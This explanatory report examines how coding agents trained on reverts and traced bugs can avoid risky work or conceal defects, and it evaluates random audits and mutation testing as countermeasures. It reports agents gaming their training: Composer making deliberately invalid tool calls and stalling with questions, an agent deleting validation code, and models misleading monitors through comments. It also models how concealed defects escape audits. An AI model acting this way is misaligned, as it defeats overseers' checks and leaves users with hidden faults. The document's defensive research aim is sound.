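# Countermeasures against coding agents that evade penalties for reverts and defects

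## How reverts and later defects become a penalty, and how agents avoid it

A coding agent is a language model that edits a code repository, runs tools and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. Developers can train it on what happens to those changes after a software project accepts them. If a maintainer later undoes a change or traces a bug back to it, the agent's score for that work goes down, and training makes similar work less likely. This signal is useful because real use reveals faults that prepared tests miss. But an agent can protect its score without writing better code, by avoiding risky jobs or by leaving faults where nobody finds them in time. Proposed remedies include auditing random changes in depth, planting faults to see whether tests catch them, adjusting penalties to account for how much the code has run, having people check a sample, and giving valuable work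 a higher reward.

### How a change enters the code, and how it leaves

A software project keeps its code in a shared repository, along with a history of recorded changes, called commits. A contributor usually works on a separate line of development called a branch and then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge the changes from one branch into another. Automated checks build the program and run its tests. Other contributors read the changed lines, comment on them and ask for revisions. Once the change has passed the required reviews and checks, someone merges it into the main code.

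A merged change can still be wrong, because tests cover only what somebody thought to test. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of machine-written code, cites a sample of SWE-bench Verified benchmark tasks in which 28.5% had tests that accepted an incorrect patch. If a change proves faulty after merging, a maintainer can revert it. GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* explains that this creates a new pull request undoing the old one, so the history holds both the change and its removal. If the revert conflicts with later work, maintainers may have to undo individual commits, and writing a fix on top is often easier.

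Reverts are common enough to learn from. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found reverts for 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% from Devin, another agent, and 11.5% from people. He identified reverts by the wording of later commit messages, so he would have missed cases where a maintainer rewrote the faulty lines without mentioning it. The rates also depend on the difficulty of the jobs as well as the quality of the work. Users choose which agent gets which job, and an agent that receives small, well-specified jobs will tend to have fewer reverts however good it is. An agent that could pick its own jobs could gain the same advantage by picking jobs like these.

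### From a bug fix back to its cause

Many defects never lead to a revert. A user reports a bug weeks later, a developer fixes it, and somebody then has to work out which earlier change introduced it. This step is called attribution, and the usual automatic method is SZZ, named after the three researchers who published it in 2005. According to *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026), SZZ takes the lines that the fix changed, finds the commits that last touched them, and reports those commits as the source of the bug. For example, if a fix in May changes "less than or equal" to "less than" on a line last changed by a commit in March, SZZ attributes the bug to the March commit.

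The method makes mistakes, most clearly when a fix only adds missing code and so leaves no old line to look up. Higo and colleagues ran nine tool configurations on 14 such cases, and none identified any change as the one that introduced the bug. A language model can do the search instead. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code 79 real bug fixes with no instructions on how to search. It scored 0.771 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed changes and wrongly blamed ones, while the best of ten existing methods scored 0.696.

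A defect therefore leads to a penalty only if it causes a visible problem, somebody notices and fixes it, and the trace leads to the right change. All of this has to happen within the attribution window, the period after the merge in which a revert or a defect still counts.

The designer also has to decide what counts as a bad outcome, and training will then optimise for whatever definition they pick. Kraishan's revert rates for agents range from 6.1% to 14.5% over 90 days, while *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a count in which a fix followed only 3.68% of agents' pull requests within 30 days. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows how much published studies of this kind differ in what they count. Some count any later commit to the same file, while others count only fixes that people have verified. It argues that these choices determine how agents' code is judged.

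### How training turns a score into behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and training updates the model's weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a common setup for coding agents, in which the agent produces a group of separate solutions to a sampled problem and training updates the weights according to the quality of those solutions. In a widely used version called GRPO, each attempt's effect on the update depends on how far its score is above or below the group's average.

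Suppose four comparable changes are all merged, with a reward of 1 for a merge and a penalty of 5 for a traced defect. Three are clean and score 1. The fourth has a bug that somebody traces, so it scores −4. The average is −0.25, which puts the three clean changes 1.25 above it and the fourth 3.75 below. The update makes whatever the agent did in the fourth change less likely, including any carelessness but also the choice to take on something difficult. Because the update uses only the scores, it reinforces a change that earned 1 because nobody noticed its bug as much as one that earned 1 because it was correct.

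Average reward predicts much of the behavior that such training produces. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models on several tasks, including judging whether a short program was correct. The answer "correct" always earned a fixed reward *b*, without a check. The answer "buggy" earned *r*, but only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail, which it did with probability *p*. On a buggy program, the average reward was therefore *pr* for trying to show the bug and *b* for bluffing that the program was correct. No run in which *pr* exceeded *b* ended with the model collapsed into bluffing. Below that point, runs generally did collapse, unless practice raised *p* in time. But when *pr* was three times *b*, the two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The models gave single answers that were scored immediately, so average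 reward is only a first approximation for an agent whose work is judged weeks later.

### Avoidance and concealment

Avoidance means escaping the penalty by declining, deferring or shrinking risky work. For example, an agent might leave an old payment module alone, ask another question instead of starting, or make the smallest edit that could pass for an answer. The code it does write may be good, but the project still loses the work it avoided.

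Concealment means leaving a defect where people are unlikely to find it, or to trace it within the window. The defect may be in code that seldom runs, the program may suppress an error without reporting it, or the failure may appear only after the window has closed. The work gets done, but the defect affects the software's users later.

Neither term implies that the agent has a plan. If training penalises only the failures that are noticed, it favours unnoticed ones, whether or not the model represents anything like "hiding". Many flaws also persist through ordinary neglect. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 22.7% of agent-introduced issues detectable by automatic code analysis were still in the latest version of the repositories. This suggests that detectable flaws can remain for a long time, but it is not evidence of concealment.

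Monitoring can detect an agent that avoids work more easily than one that conceals defects. An agent that avoids work makes fewer edits and refuses more tasks, and anyone tracking those rates can see the change. When an agent conceals defects, the recorded defect count falls, just as it would if the agent's code had improved.

### Cursor's Composer

The clearest published case of avoidance comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor and its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model on customers' reactions. The editor records what users do after Composer responds, and software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals. The team updates the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so a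 new version can reach users several times a day. In a trial against the existing version of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer avoided the penalties in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. The training pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures went unpenalized. Jackson and colleagues write that the model "figured out" this method and used it deliberately, but training could produce the same behavior without any such insight. Each penalty for a failed attempt with valid calls makes such attempts less likely and shifts probability to other responses, including those that are never penalized. The team fixed the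 problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

The second concerned edits, which supplied part of the reward. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Because of a quirk in the reward function, this incentive never reversed, however many questions the model asked. Left unchecked, the editing rate fell sharply. The team noticed the decline in its monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilise the rate. The published account does not give the new formula.

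This second evasion is harder to fix. A flat penalty works for deliberately broken tool calls because they are never useful. But a clarifying question is often what a good engineer would ask, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Penalising every question would make the agent edit recklessly instead of being timid.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in this kind of training than in a simulation, because real users object when the work does not get done, and each attempted cheat then serves as a bug report. This is persuasive for problems users can see. Composer's users respond within about an hour of a suggested edit. In that time they will notice that the model keeps asking questions, but they are much less likely to notice a fault that shows up a month later. The case therefore shows avoidance under fast user feedback, but not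 what happens under a penalty for reverts or traced bugs.

A slower penalty would also fit this training method badly. At one checkpoint every five hours, a 90-day window would close about 430 checkpoints after the version that wrote the change. Cursor values speed because its training works best on data from the current model. That creates pressure for a short window, which leaves late failures unpenalized.

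Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) met a cruder form of this problem in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They at first rewarded a model only for code in which an automatic detector found no defects, and the model learned to write empty code or bare comments. They then averaged the detector's score with the share of functional tests the code passed, and gave −1 to code that would not run. The detector judged the code before any merge, but a penalty for later defects can also be avoided by writing no code, unless the agent is separately rewarded for doing the work.

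### The missing evidence on concealment

Searches of the research literature found no documented case of a coding agent that learned to hide defects because it was penalized for reverts or for bugs traced to its code. The closest evidence comes from earlier stages of training, where automatic graders or monitors judge the work.

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, warn that penalising suspicious outputs leaves the faulty test exploitable and can drive models to disguise their shortcuts when a monitor reads their reasoning. They propose leaving the reward for an exploit unchanged, which removes the motive to hide it, and repairing the test that allowed it. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an experiment in which a monitor of this kind became ineffective as the model learned to mislead it with code comments. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World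 Code Repair* (2025), longer training raised the success rate of an agent's pull requests to 65%, but the agent did so by removing the validation code. A later Cursor post on Composer 2.5 reports unexpected reward hacking in synthetic tasks as the model became more capable.

These results make concealment after a merge plausible. Models have learned to disable a check and to mislead a monitor when the reward favoured it, and a penalty that depends on discovery creates a similar incentive. Nobody has shown whether the incentive is strong enough to matter when the signal is so late and so noisy. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because defects that agents hid well would go unnoticed.

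### The incentive in numbers

An illustrative example makes the problem concrete. The numbers are invented. A merge earns 1 and a traced defect costs 5, so the expected reward for a merged change is

expected reward = 1 − 5 × (chance of a defect) × (chance that someone finds a defect, if there is one)

where "finds" stands for the whole chain from the first failure to a correct trace inside the window. The agent can make a safe change, take on a risky one openly, or take on the same risky change and conceal the risk.

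| Change | Chance of a defect | Chance of finding it | Expected reward | Chance of a defect nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | – | 1.00 | 0 |
| Risky, done openly | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Risky, concealed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.27 |

The concealed version has more defects because code that suppresses errors gives its author fewer chances to catch them. It leaves the project with nearly three times as many unfound defects as the open version, yet it earns 0.35 more. The safe change earns the most. Even if the risky change is a migration that the project badly needs, it starts from the same reward of 1 as a spelling correction when merged, because the reward has no term for the project's needs.

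Raising or lowering the penalty does not help. If the penalty is 10 instead of 5, the open change earns 0, the concealed one 0.70 and the safe one 1. If it is 1, they earn 0.90, 0.97 and 1. The order is the same for any positive penalty because it depends only on how often each kind of change leads to a traced defect.

Better detection alone would remove the incentive to conceal, but the migration would still not happen. If someone found every defect, the open change would earn 0 and the concealed one −0.50, while the safe change would still earn the most, at 1.

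When a risky change is worth making, a remedy therefore restores the incentive only if making the change openly earns the agent more than concealing it and more than making a safe change instead. Some risky changes are a bad idea, and the agent should decline those.

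## The case for deep audits of randomly chosen merged changes

A deep audit is a costly, thorough examination of one merged change, including behaviour that the change's own tests do not cover. The proposed remedy is to audit randomly chosen merged changes and penalise the agent for any defect the auditor finds, as if a user had reported it.

Deep audits can find concealed faults sooner than ordinary use does. Users find faults by accident, so a fault in an error handler that runs twice a year can go unnoticed for a long time. An examiner can cause the error on purpose and test the handler within an afternoon. The examiner also starts from the change itself, so nobody has to trace a symptom back through months of later edits, and the audit can finish well before the attribution window closes.

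Drawing the changes after the merge also matters, because the agent then cannot know while writing the code which ones will be audited, so it cannot save its careful work for those. It also cannot gain by moving a defect to a file that gets less attention, provided the odds of selection do not depend on anything the agent controls.

### One audit, from draw to verdict

In an invented example, an online shop asks an agent to show prices in the customer's currency, and the agent writes code that fetches the exchange rate from an outside service. If the service doesn't respond, the code catches the error, logs nothing and uses a rate of 1, so a jacket priced at 100 euros sells for 100 dollars. The agent's tests pass because they replace the service with a stand-in that always responds. A reviewer approves the pull request, and somebody merges it.

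A few days later, a program that the agent cannot read or influence draws this change from the list of recent merges. The examiner restores the repository as it stood just after the merge. A change can break code in files its author never opened, so the examiner runs every test, and they all pass.

The next step is fault injection. The examiner deliberately breaks the new code, for instance by making the conversion return the price unchanged, and runs the tests again. If they still pass, they never checked the converted amount. Agents often write tests with this weakness. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes tests that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that handles incoming mail. The tests still passed when the function's body was just "return 0", because GPT-5.4 had chosen a scenario in which zero was the right answer.

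Then the examiner reads the branches that no test has run. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, lists useful things to look for, including incomplete branch handling, hard-coded examples, wrong defaults and a fix made in only one of several similar places. It pairs each suspected problem with a test that would confirm or refute it. The untested branch in the shop's code is the error handler, so the examiner writes a test in which the service is down, and the code prices the jacket at 100 dollars.

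The audit ends in a verdict of no defect, honest defect or concealed defect. The wrong price is clearly a defect, but calling it concealed takes more evidence. That evidence could be log entries in which the agent saw the conversion fail and then silenced the error, or a claim in its pull request that outages are handled correctly. If the agent had instead written in the description that the code falls back to a rate of 1, the same lines would be an honest mistake that the reviewer also missed. The verdict should be based on what the agent did and wrote, not on a guess about its motive.

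### How many changes to audit

The usual way to work out how much checking is enough comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats an offence as an ordinary choice: a person commits it if the expected utility is higher than they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. If the offence brings *Y*, the chance of conviction is *p* and the punishment is worth *f*, the expected utility is

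*p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*)

where U is the value the person places on an outcome. For someone indifferent to risk this reduces to *Y* − *pf*. The offence stops paying once *p* × *f* is larger than whatever it gains over the alternative.

For a coding agent with a risky job in hand, the alternative to concealing the risk is doing the job openly. In the earlier example a merge earned 1 and a traced defect cost 5. The open version had a defect with probability 0.2, which users' reports exposed half the time. The concealed version had one with probability 0.3, which they exposed one time in ten. Now add audits. A defect escapes only if both the users and the examiner miss it, so

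chance of finding a defect = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *s*

where *u* is the chance that users' reports lead to it, and *s* is the share of changes audited times the share of defects an audit finds.

Suppose examiners audit 30% of changes and find 80% of the defects in them, so *s* is 0.24. The chance of finding a defect in the open change rises from 0.5 to 0.62, so its reward is 1 − 5 × 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.38. The chance for the concealed change rises from 0.1 to 0.316, so its reward is 1 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.316 = 0.53. The audits reduce the advantage of concealment from 0.35 to 0.15 but do not eliminate it.

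The two rewards are equal when 0.5 − 0.5*s* = 0.85 − 1.35*s*, which gives *s* ≈ 0.41. With 80% detection, that means auditing about 51% of changes, and both versions then earn about 0.29.

A separate penalty for concealment can make the open change the better option for the agent with fewer audits. Raising the general penalty still leaves the concealed change ahead, but a penalty applied only to concealment found by an audit can reverse the order. At the 30% audit rate, the concealed change incurs this penalty with probability 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072. By Becker's condition, 0.072 times the penalty must exceed the concealed change's remaining advantage of 0.15, so a penalty slightly above 2 is enough. A penalty of 3 lowers the concealed change's expected value to 0.31, below the open change's 0.38. At that penalty, the two changes break even when 25% of changes are audited.

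| Audits (80% detection) | Risky, done openly | Risky, concealed | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 30% of changes | 0.38 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 51% of changes | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 30%, with an extra 3 for concealment | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| All changes | 0.10 | −0.23 | 1.00 |

The last column stays the same, so audits still give the agent no reason to take on a risky job. They even make the safe change more attractive by comparison, because they also find more honest defects. Experiments are needed to determine whether agents respond by doing less useful work.

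### A uniform draw or a weighted one

A uniform draw gives every merged change the same chance of an audit, so much of the budget goes to low-risk changes such as spelling corrections. Suppose 40% of changes are risky and the budget covers 30% of all changes. With the same budget, a draw weighted by risk could audit 51% of the risky changes and 16% of the rest. The 51% rate reaches the break-even point without an extra penalty for concealment.

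Weighting has two drawbacks, though. First, if the risk score depends on things like the size of the edit or the wording of the description, training will favour whatever lowers the score. The agent might split a risky change into six small ones, or add a doubtful line to a change that is otherwise documentation. Second, weighting reduces the reward for honest risky work. In the example, an open risky change earns 0.29 under the weighted draw and 0.38 under the uniform one, compared with 1.00 for the safe change.

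A uniform draw also gives the team an unbiased estimate of the defect rate, which it otherwise lacks. If user reports fall while the defect rate in randomly audited changes stays the same, the defects have only become harder for users to find. A weighted draw can supply the same estimate if the team records each change's probability of selection and divides its audit result by that probability, a correction called inverse-propensity weighting. This works only if every change has some chance of selection. A sensible compromise is therefore a minimum audit rate for all changes, with extra audits for parts of the system, such as payments, where a hidden fault would do the most harm.

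### What deeper checks find in patches that passed

The case for deep audits assumes that a thorough examination finds faults that ordinary checks missed. The best evidence for this comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, where an agent's patch counts as correct if it passes a set of tests.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, checked 877 passing patches from three agents in stages much like those of an audit. The benchmark had run only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests that would pass on the agent's patch and fail on the developers' fix, or the reverse, and ran each test 20 times on both versions to exclude unreliable ones.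 These tests showed that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes.

A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong, so Wang and colleagues studied 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. Half of the wrong ones had passed the developers' full test suite. Extrapolating from the sample, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

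One of their cases closely resembles the shop's silent fallback. Users of SymPy, a mathematics library, had complained that in a certain mode the program rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch turned off the check in that mode, which resolved the complaint but meant the program no longer rejected coordinates that really were imaginary. Nothing suggests that a training penalty taught the agent to do this, but users would take a long time to report this kind of defect.

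Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found more in a later and larger study, *SWE-ABS*, which re-examined 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. They identified the lines that affect each fix or depend on it, wrote tests for the lines that no test had run, then generated plausible but wrong fixes and added tests to reject those. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In one task, the original tests had tried only text passwords, and 25 patches failed when a new test used a number. *Probe to Generate* (2026), which strengthens the tests in a different way, reports smaller drops of 4.2% to 9.0% in the success rates of ten leading agents.

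The studies used different agents and methods, so the gap between 11% and 20% does not measure the benefit of extra effort. The rates also do not carry over directly to merged code, since no maintainer had reviewed and accepted these patches. A more serious limit is that all three studies had the developers' correct fix to compare against. An examiner of new work has no such fix, and would have to compare the change with the written request or with a second, independent solution. The studies also do not count missed defects, so the 80% detection rate in the example remains an assumption.

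### Evidence from village roads

The other assumption is that the prospect of an audit changes behaviour. Good field evidence supports this for people. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes a randomised experiment on road projects in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen areas, villages learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and present their findings at an open village meeting.

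To measure theft independently, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel had gone in, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. About 27.7% of the reported spending on the roads was missing in the ordinary villages, compared with 19.2% in the villages expecting an audit. Depending on the statistical method and the spending counted, the estimated reduction ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points, and most of the estimates were statistically significant. Theft was no lower in villages that had an audit both during and after construction than in those still waiting for their only audit. Olken concludes that the threat of an audit reduced theft, rather than the auditors' corrections.

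The study is evidence that audits deter misconduct, but not that auditing a sample is enough. It compared a 4% chance of an audit with a 100% chance and tested nothing in between. Olken conjectures that a rate of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit at much less cost. The only sampled audits in the data were at the ordinary 4% rate, under which more than a quarter of the money went missing.

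Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt, and could not prove theft. The auditors did not check who got the jobs, and relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road in audited villages, where about 30% of households overall had such work. Olken cautiously interprets this as one form of corruption replacing another. Similarly, a coding agent might keep its error handlers clean because examiners read them, while faults accumulate in configuration files that examiners skip.

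Village officials could also respond to the announcement of an audit before any auditor arrived. Training changes a model's weights only through penalties it actually applies, so researchers have to test on models whether a sampled penalty works.

### Objections

The obvious drawback is cost. In Olken's study, an audit cost about $335 on a project of roughly $8,900, or 4%, and reduced theft by an estimated $468. Software audits will rarely have such a good ratio of benefit to cost, because examining a change thoroughly can take as long as writing it, and agents can produce changes faster than people can examine them. Language models can do part of the work. Wang and colleagues generated their tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, and a good test stays useful long after the audit. But shallower audits are a false economy, because their effect depends on the audit rate multiplied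 by the detection rate. If examiners find 50% of defects instead of 80%, the break-even audit rate without an extra charge rises from 51% of changes to 82%. The same is true of lighter reviews by people.

Distinguishing concealment from honest error is harder than finding the error. Even with the correct fix in front of them, Wang and colleagues could not decide whether 51 of their 77 patches were wrong, because the issues had not specified the disputed behaviour. Examiners can also reject good work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that 53 of the 500 tasks in *SWE-ABS* at first had new tests tied to the details of the developers' fix. A valid solution written differently could have failed these tests, and the team had to revise or remove them.

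The extra penalty of 3 leaves only a little room for such mistakes. At the 30% audit rate, the examiner has to correctly label at least 68% of the concealed defects they find, or the open change still gets a lower reward than the concealed one. If they correctly label 80%, they can mislabel up to about 19% of honest defects as concealed before the open change again gets the lower reward.

Those figures also assume that examiners find concealed defects as easily as honest ones. This is the weakest point in the case, because whatever hides a defect from users may also hide it from examiners. If examiners find 80% of honest defects but only 50% of concealed ones, the concealed change earns 0.51 even after the extra penalty, well above 0.38. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests deliberately writing plausible bad patches, including ones that suppress an exception or handle only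 the common case, and keeping the tests that catch them. A team could plant such patches among the audited changes and measure how many its examiners find.

Auditing very little and punishing very hard may deter less well than Becker's model implies. In Becker's model, if offenders are indifferent to risk, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment deters them equally well and costs less to enforce. In the example, auditing 1% of changes would require an extra charge of about 143 to make concealment and openness equal. But Becker cites estimates for seven felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had more effect on crime than the severity of the punishment. He also mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is severe, and an examiner unsure whether a defect was an honest mistake would have the same reason to hesitate.

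In many versions of GRPO, the training method that compares each attempt with the average of its group, a larger penalty does not make up for rarer audits. These versions also divide by the spread of the group's scores, so if one attempt in four incurs a penalty and the other three earn 1, the update is the same whether the penalty is 8 or 148. In versions without that division, the size of the penalty matters, but a single audit would outweigh everything else. With a penalty of 148, the penalised change would score −147 and the other three would each be 37 points above the group's average. Training would then strongly reinforce whatever those three contained, including any defects nobody had audited.

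## The case for mutation testing and tests aimed at rarely executed code

A deep audit examines a change after the merge, so the agent receives a penalty for any defect the audit finds. Tests can run the same code before the merge, when the agent can still repair a defect without a penalty. In the currency shop, a test that makes the exchange-rate service time out would reveal the wrong price in seconds, and the agent could fix the error handler before the merge. Tests also suit the way developers train these agents, because the results arrive within minutes or hours of the edit.

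Tests mostly run the same code that everyday use runs, so they can leave defects in rarely executed code undetected. Mutation testing measures whether a project's tests would detect a fault in a given line, and targeted test generation produces tests for the code that existing tests miss.

### A retry function and its mutants

Suppose the shop asks the agent to replace the silent fallback with retries, and the agent writes this function in Python:

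```python
def fetch_rate(service, currency):
    attempts = 0
    while attempts < 3:
        try:
            return service.get(currency)
        except Timeout:
            attempts = attempts + 1
    raise RateUnavailable(currency)
```

The function requests a rate from the service and retries if the request times out. After three timeouts it raises an error, so the checkout can stop the sale instead of charging a wrong price. The agent adds two tests, one where the service responds immediately and one where it times out once before responding. Both tests check for the correct rate, and both pass.

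Mutation testing checks these tests by damaging the code on purpose, as the examiner did by hand in the audit example. A tool creates a mutant, which is a copy of the function with one small fault, and runs the tests on it. A test that fails has killed the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives, and the tests would also have missed that fault if the agent had made it by accident.

| Mutant | Effect | Two original tests | With a third test |
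|---|---|---|---|
| `attempts < 3` becomes `attempts > 3` | Never contacts the service | Killed | Killed |
| `attempts < 3` becomes `attempts < 2` | Gives up after two timeouts | Survives | Killed |
| `attempts + 1` becomes `attempts - 1` | Retries forever in an outage | Survives | Killed |
| The `raise` line disappears | Returns no rate and no error | Survives | Killed |
| `attempts < 3` becomes `attempts != 3` | None | Survives | Survives |

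The mutant that subtracts 1 would freeze the checkout in a real outage. It survives even though the second test runs the altered line, because one timeout is too few to reveal the endless loop. A coverage report, which lists the lines that tests have run, would mark this line as tested.

The third test makes the service time out every time and expects exactly three requests followed by the error. It kills every mutant except the last. (For the endless loop, the tool stops the test after a time limit and counts the mutant as killed.)

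No test can kill the last mutant. The counter starts at 0 and rises by 1, so "less than 3" and "not equal to 3" end the loop at the same moment. Testers call this an equivalent mutant. No program can recognise all equivalent mutants, and trying to write a test that kills one wastes time. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent.

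The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that a test could kill. The two original tests score 1 out of 4, and the third test raises this to 4 out of 4. Tools cannot identify every equivalent mutant and usually include the ones they miss in the total, which here would make the scores 1 out of 5 and then 4 out of 5. A score below 100% therefore doesn't always mean that a test is missing.

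### Whether mutants resemble real faults

Swapping a plus for a minus looks artificial, and a test that kills such mutants is useful only if it also finds the mistakes programmers really make. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) checked whether such tests do so on Google's code. They collected 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had recently fixed, and generated almost 400,000 mutants on the lines the fixes affected. Then they looked for mutants that the old tests missed but the tests added with the fix killed. If a developer had seen such a mutant at the time and written a test to kill it, that test would probably have exposed the bug too.

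At least one such mutant was found for 1,043 of the bugs, or 70%. The old tests had already run the changes that introduced these bugs, so a coverage report would not have flagged them.

Mutation testing might have prevented fewer than 70% of the bugs, because a developer still has to see the right mutant and respond with a good test. Google shows mutants to developers as comments during code review, with at most one per line and seven per file, and only on lines that tests already run. This selection probably loses little, since mutants on the same line usually all survive or all die. Developers also seem to respond to the mutants they see. In Google's history of 14.7 million mutants, the more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote for it, and the fewer new mutants survived there. Teams chose whether to use the system, though, so this was not a randomised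 trial.

Petrović and colleagues also examined 50 of the bugs that no mutant matched. For 27 of them, a stronger or additional kind of mutation might have produced a match. For the other 23, no obvious mutation exists because the mistake was in, for example, a configuration setting or the specification. Mutation testing checks how well an algorithm is tested, so it can't reveal that the programmer chose the wrong one.

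Earlier work cited in *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, also found that mutants were broadly good substitutes for real faults, although traditional mutants missed some types of fault. Language models may narrow this gap. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, trained models on mutants that matched real bugs and showed them similar past bugs as examples. On 1,991 real Java bugs, the tests that revealed the bug also detected the new mutants in 92.6% of cases, compared with 57.9% for an earlier method that used language models. This measure differs from Google's, so the 92.6% is not comparable with Google's 70%.

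### Why error handlers matter most

Error handlers seldom run, but mistakes in them cause much of the worst damage. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five widely used distributed data storage and processing systems. In 48 of them, all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data.

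In 92% of those 48 catastrophes, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly. Only 25% of the less severe failures involved bad error handling. One case in HBase, a database, closely resembles the shop's silent fallback. HBase was splitting a table that had grown too large. It removed the record of the old section, and then the split failed because of an unreliable file system. The error handler only logged "split failed", so the data was lost. Developers fixed the bug by adding a one-line retry.

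Most of these faults would have been easy to find. In 35% of the catastrophes, the handler was plainly inadequate because it did nothing beyond logging the error, shut everything down in response to an overly broad class of errors, or contained a note to finish it later. In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty handler would have exposed the fault. The remaining handling mistakes, 34% of the total, were more complex, and the study does not include advice on finding them.

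The developers in this study were people, and nothing suggests they were hiding anything. Yuan and colleagues also started from failures, so their figures don't show how often handlers are wrong in general.

A simple scan of the code catches the most obvious cases. The team's checker, Aspirator, looks for the three inadequate patterns and found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems. An agent could get past such a scan without improving anything. The shop's original handler would probably have passed, because it was not empty and did not shut anything down. It assigned a plausible-looking rate of 1, and somebody has to run the handler to see that the rate is wrong.

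### Reaching code that seldom runs

The simplest way to find code that needs a test is to run the existing tests and list the lines they never reach. In the retry function, the two original tests never reach the line that raises the error, so a test generator would start there. This works well for handlers that fail whenever they run, like those in the 23% of catastrophes above, but less well for faults that appear only with certain data.

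For those, the tester has to choose the input. An article that Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2015) published under the same title gives an example from HBase. The code built a time range from a timestamp to that timestamp plus 1 and ignored any error, with the comment "Will never happen". But if the timestamp is the largest number its format can hold, adding 1 wraps round to a negative number. The range then ends before it begins, and the program raises the error that the handler ignores. A tester who tries the largest and smallest permitted values will find this immediately, while a user might take years to run into it. Some tools can find such inputs by working backwards from the conditions along the path to a line of code.

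Some branches run only when something outside the program fails, so the test has to cause the failure. It can replace the real service with a stand-in that times out, returns corrupted data or reports a full disk. Injecting failures at random finds some bugs, but Yuan and colleagues argue that it would miss many of those they studied. The developers of Hadoop, the project behind two of the five systems, already injected errors in their testing and still missed these failures, many of which required a rare sequence of events before the error could do any harm. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from the handler instead and working backwards to a test that triggers it.

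Although the software runs on thousands of machines, 77% of all the failures could be reproduced with a unit test, a small test of one part of the program. The test can start three processes on one computer and treat them as a cluster. In 38% of the failures, an essential event, such as a table growing large enough to divide, normally happens only after the system has been running for a long time, but a test can force it to happen.

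### Tests for future changes and tests for the present one

Meta has automated much of this work. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called ACH that starts from a written description of a concern, in this case past privacy bugs. A language model rewrites a piece of code so that it contains a similar bug. If the altered program still builds and passes the existing tests, those tests would have missed the bug. The model then checks whether the altered code behaves differently from the original, and writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the altered version. The tool runs the test on both versions to confirm this.

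In late 2024 the team applied ACH to 10,795 classes from products including WhatsApp and Instagram. It generated 9,095 mutants that built and passed the existing tests. The model classified 4,660 of them as real changes in behaviour, and ACH produced 571 tests that caught faults the existing tests could not. Of these, 277 ran no lines that the existing tests didn't already run, so a generator that kept tests only for added coverage would have discarded them.

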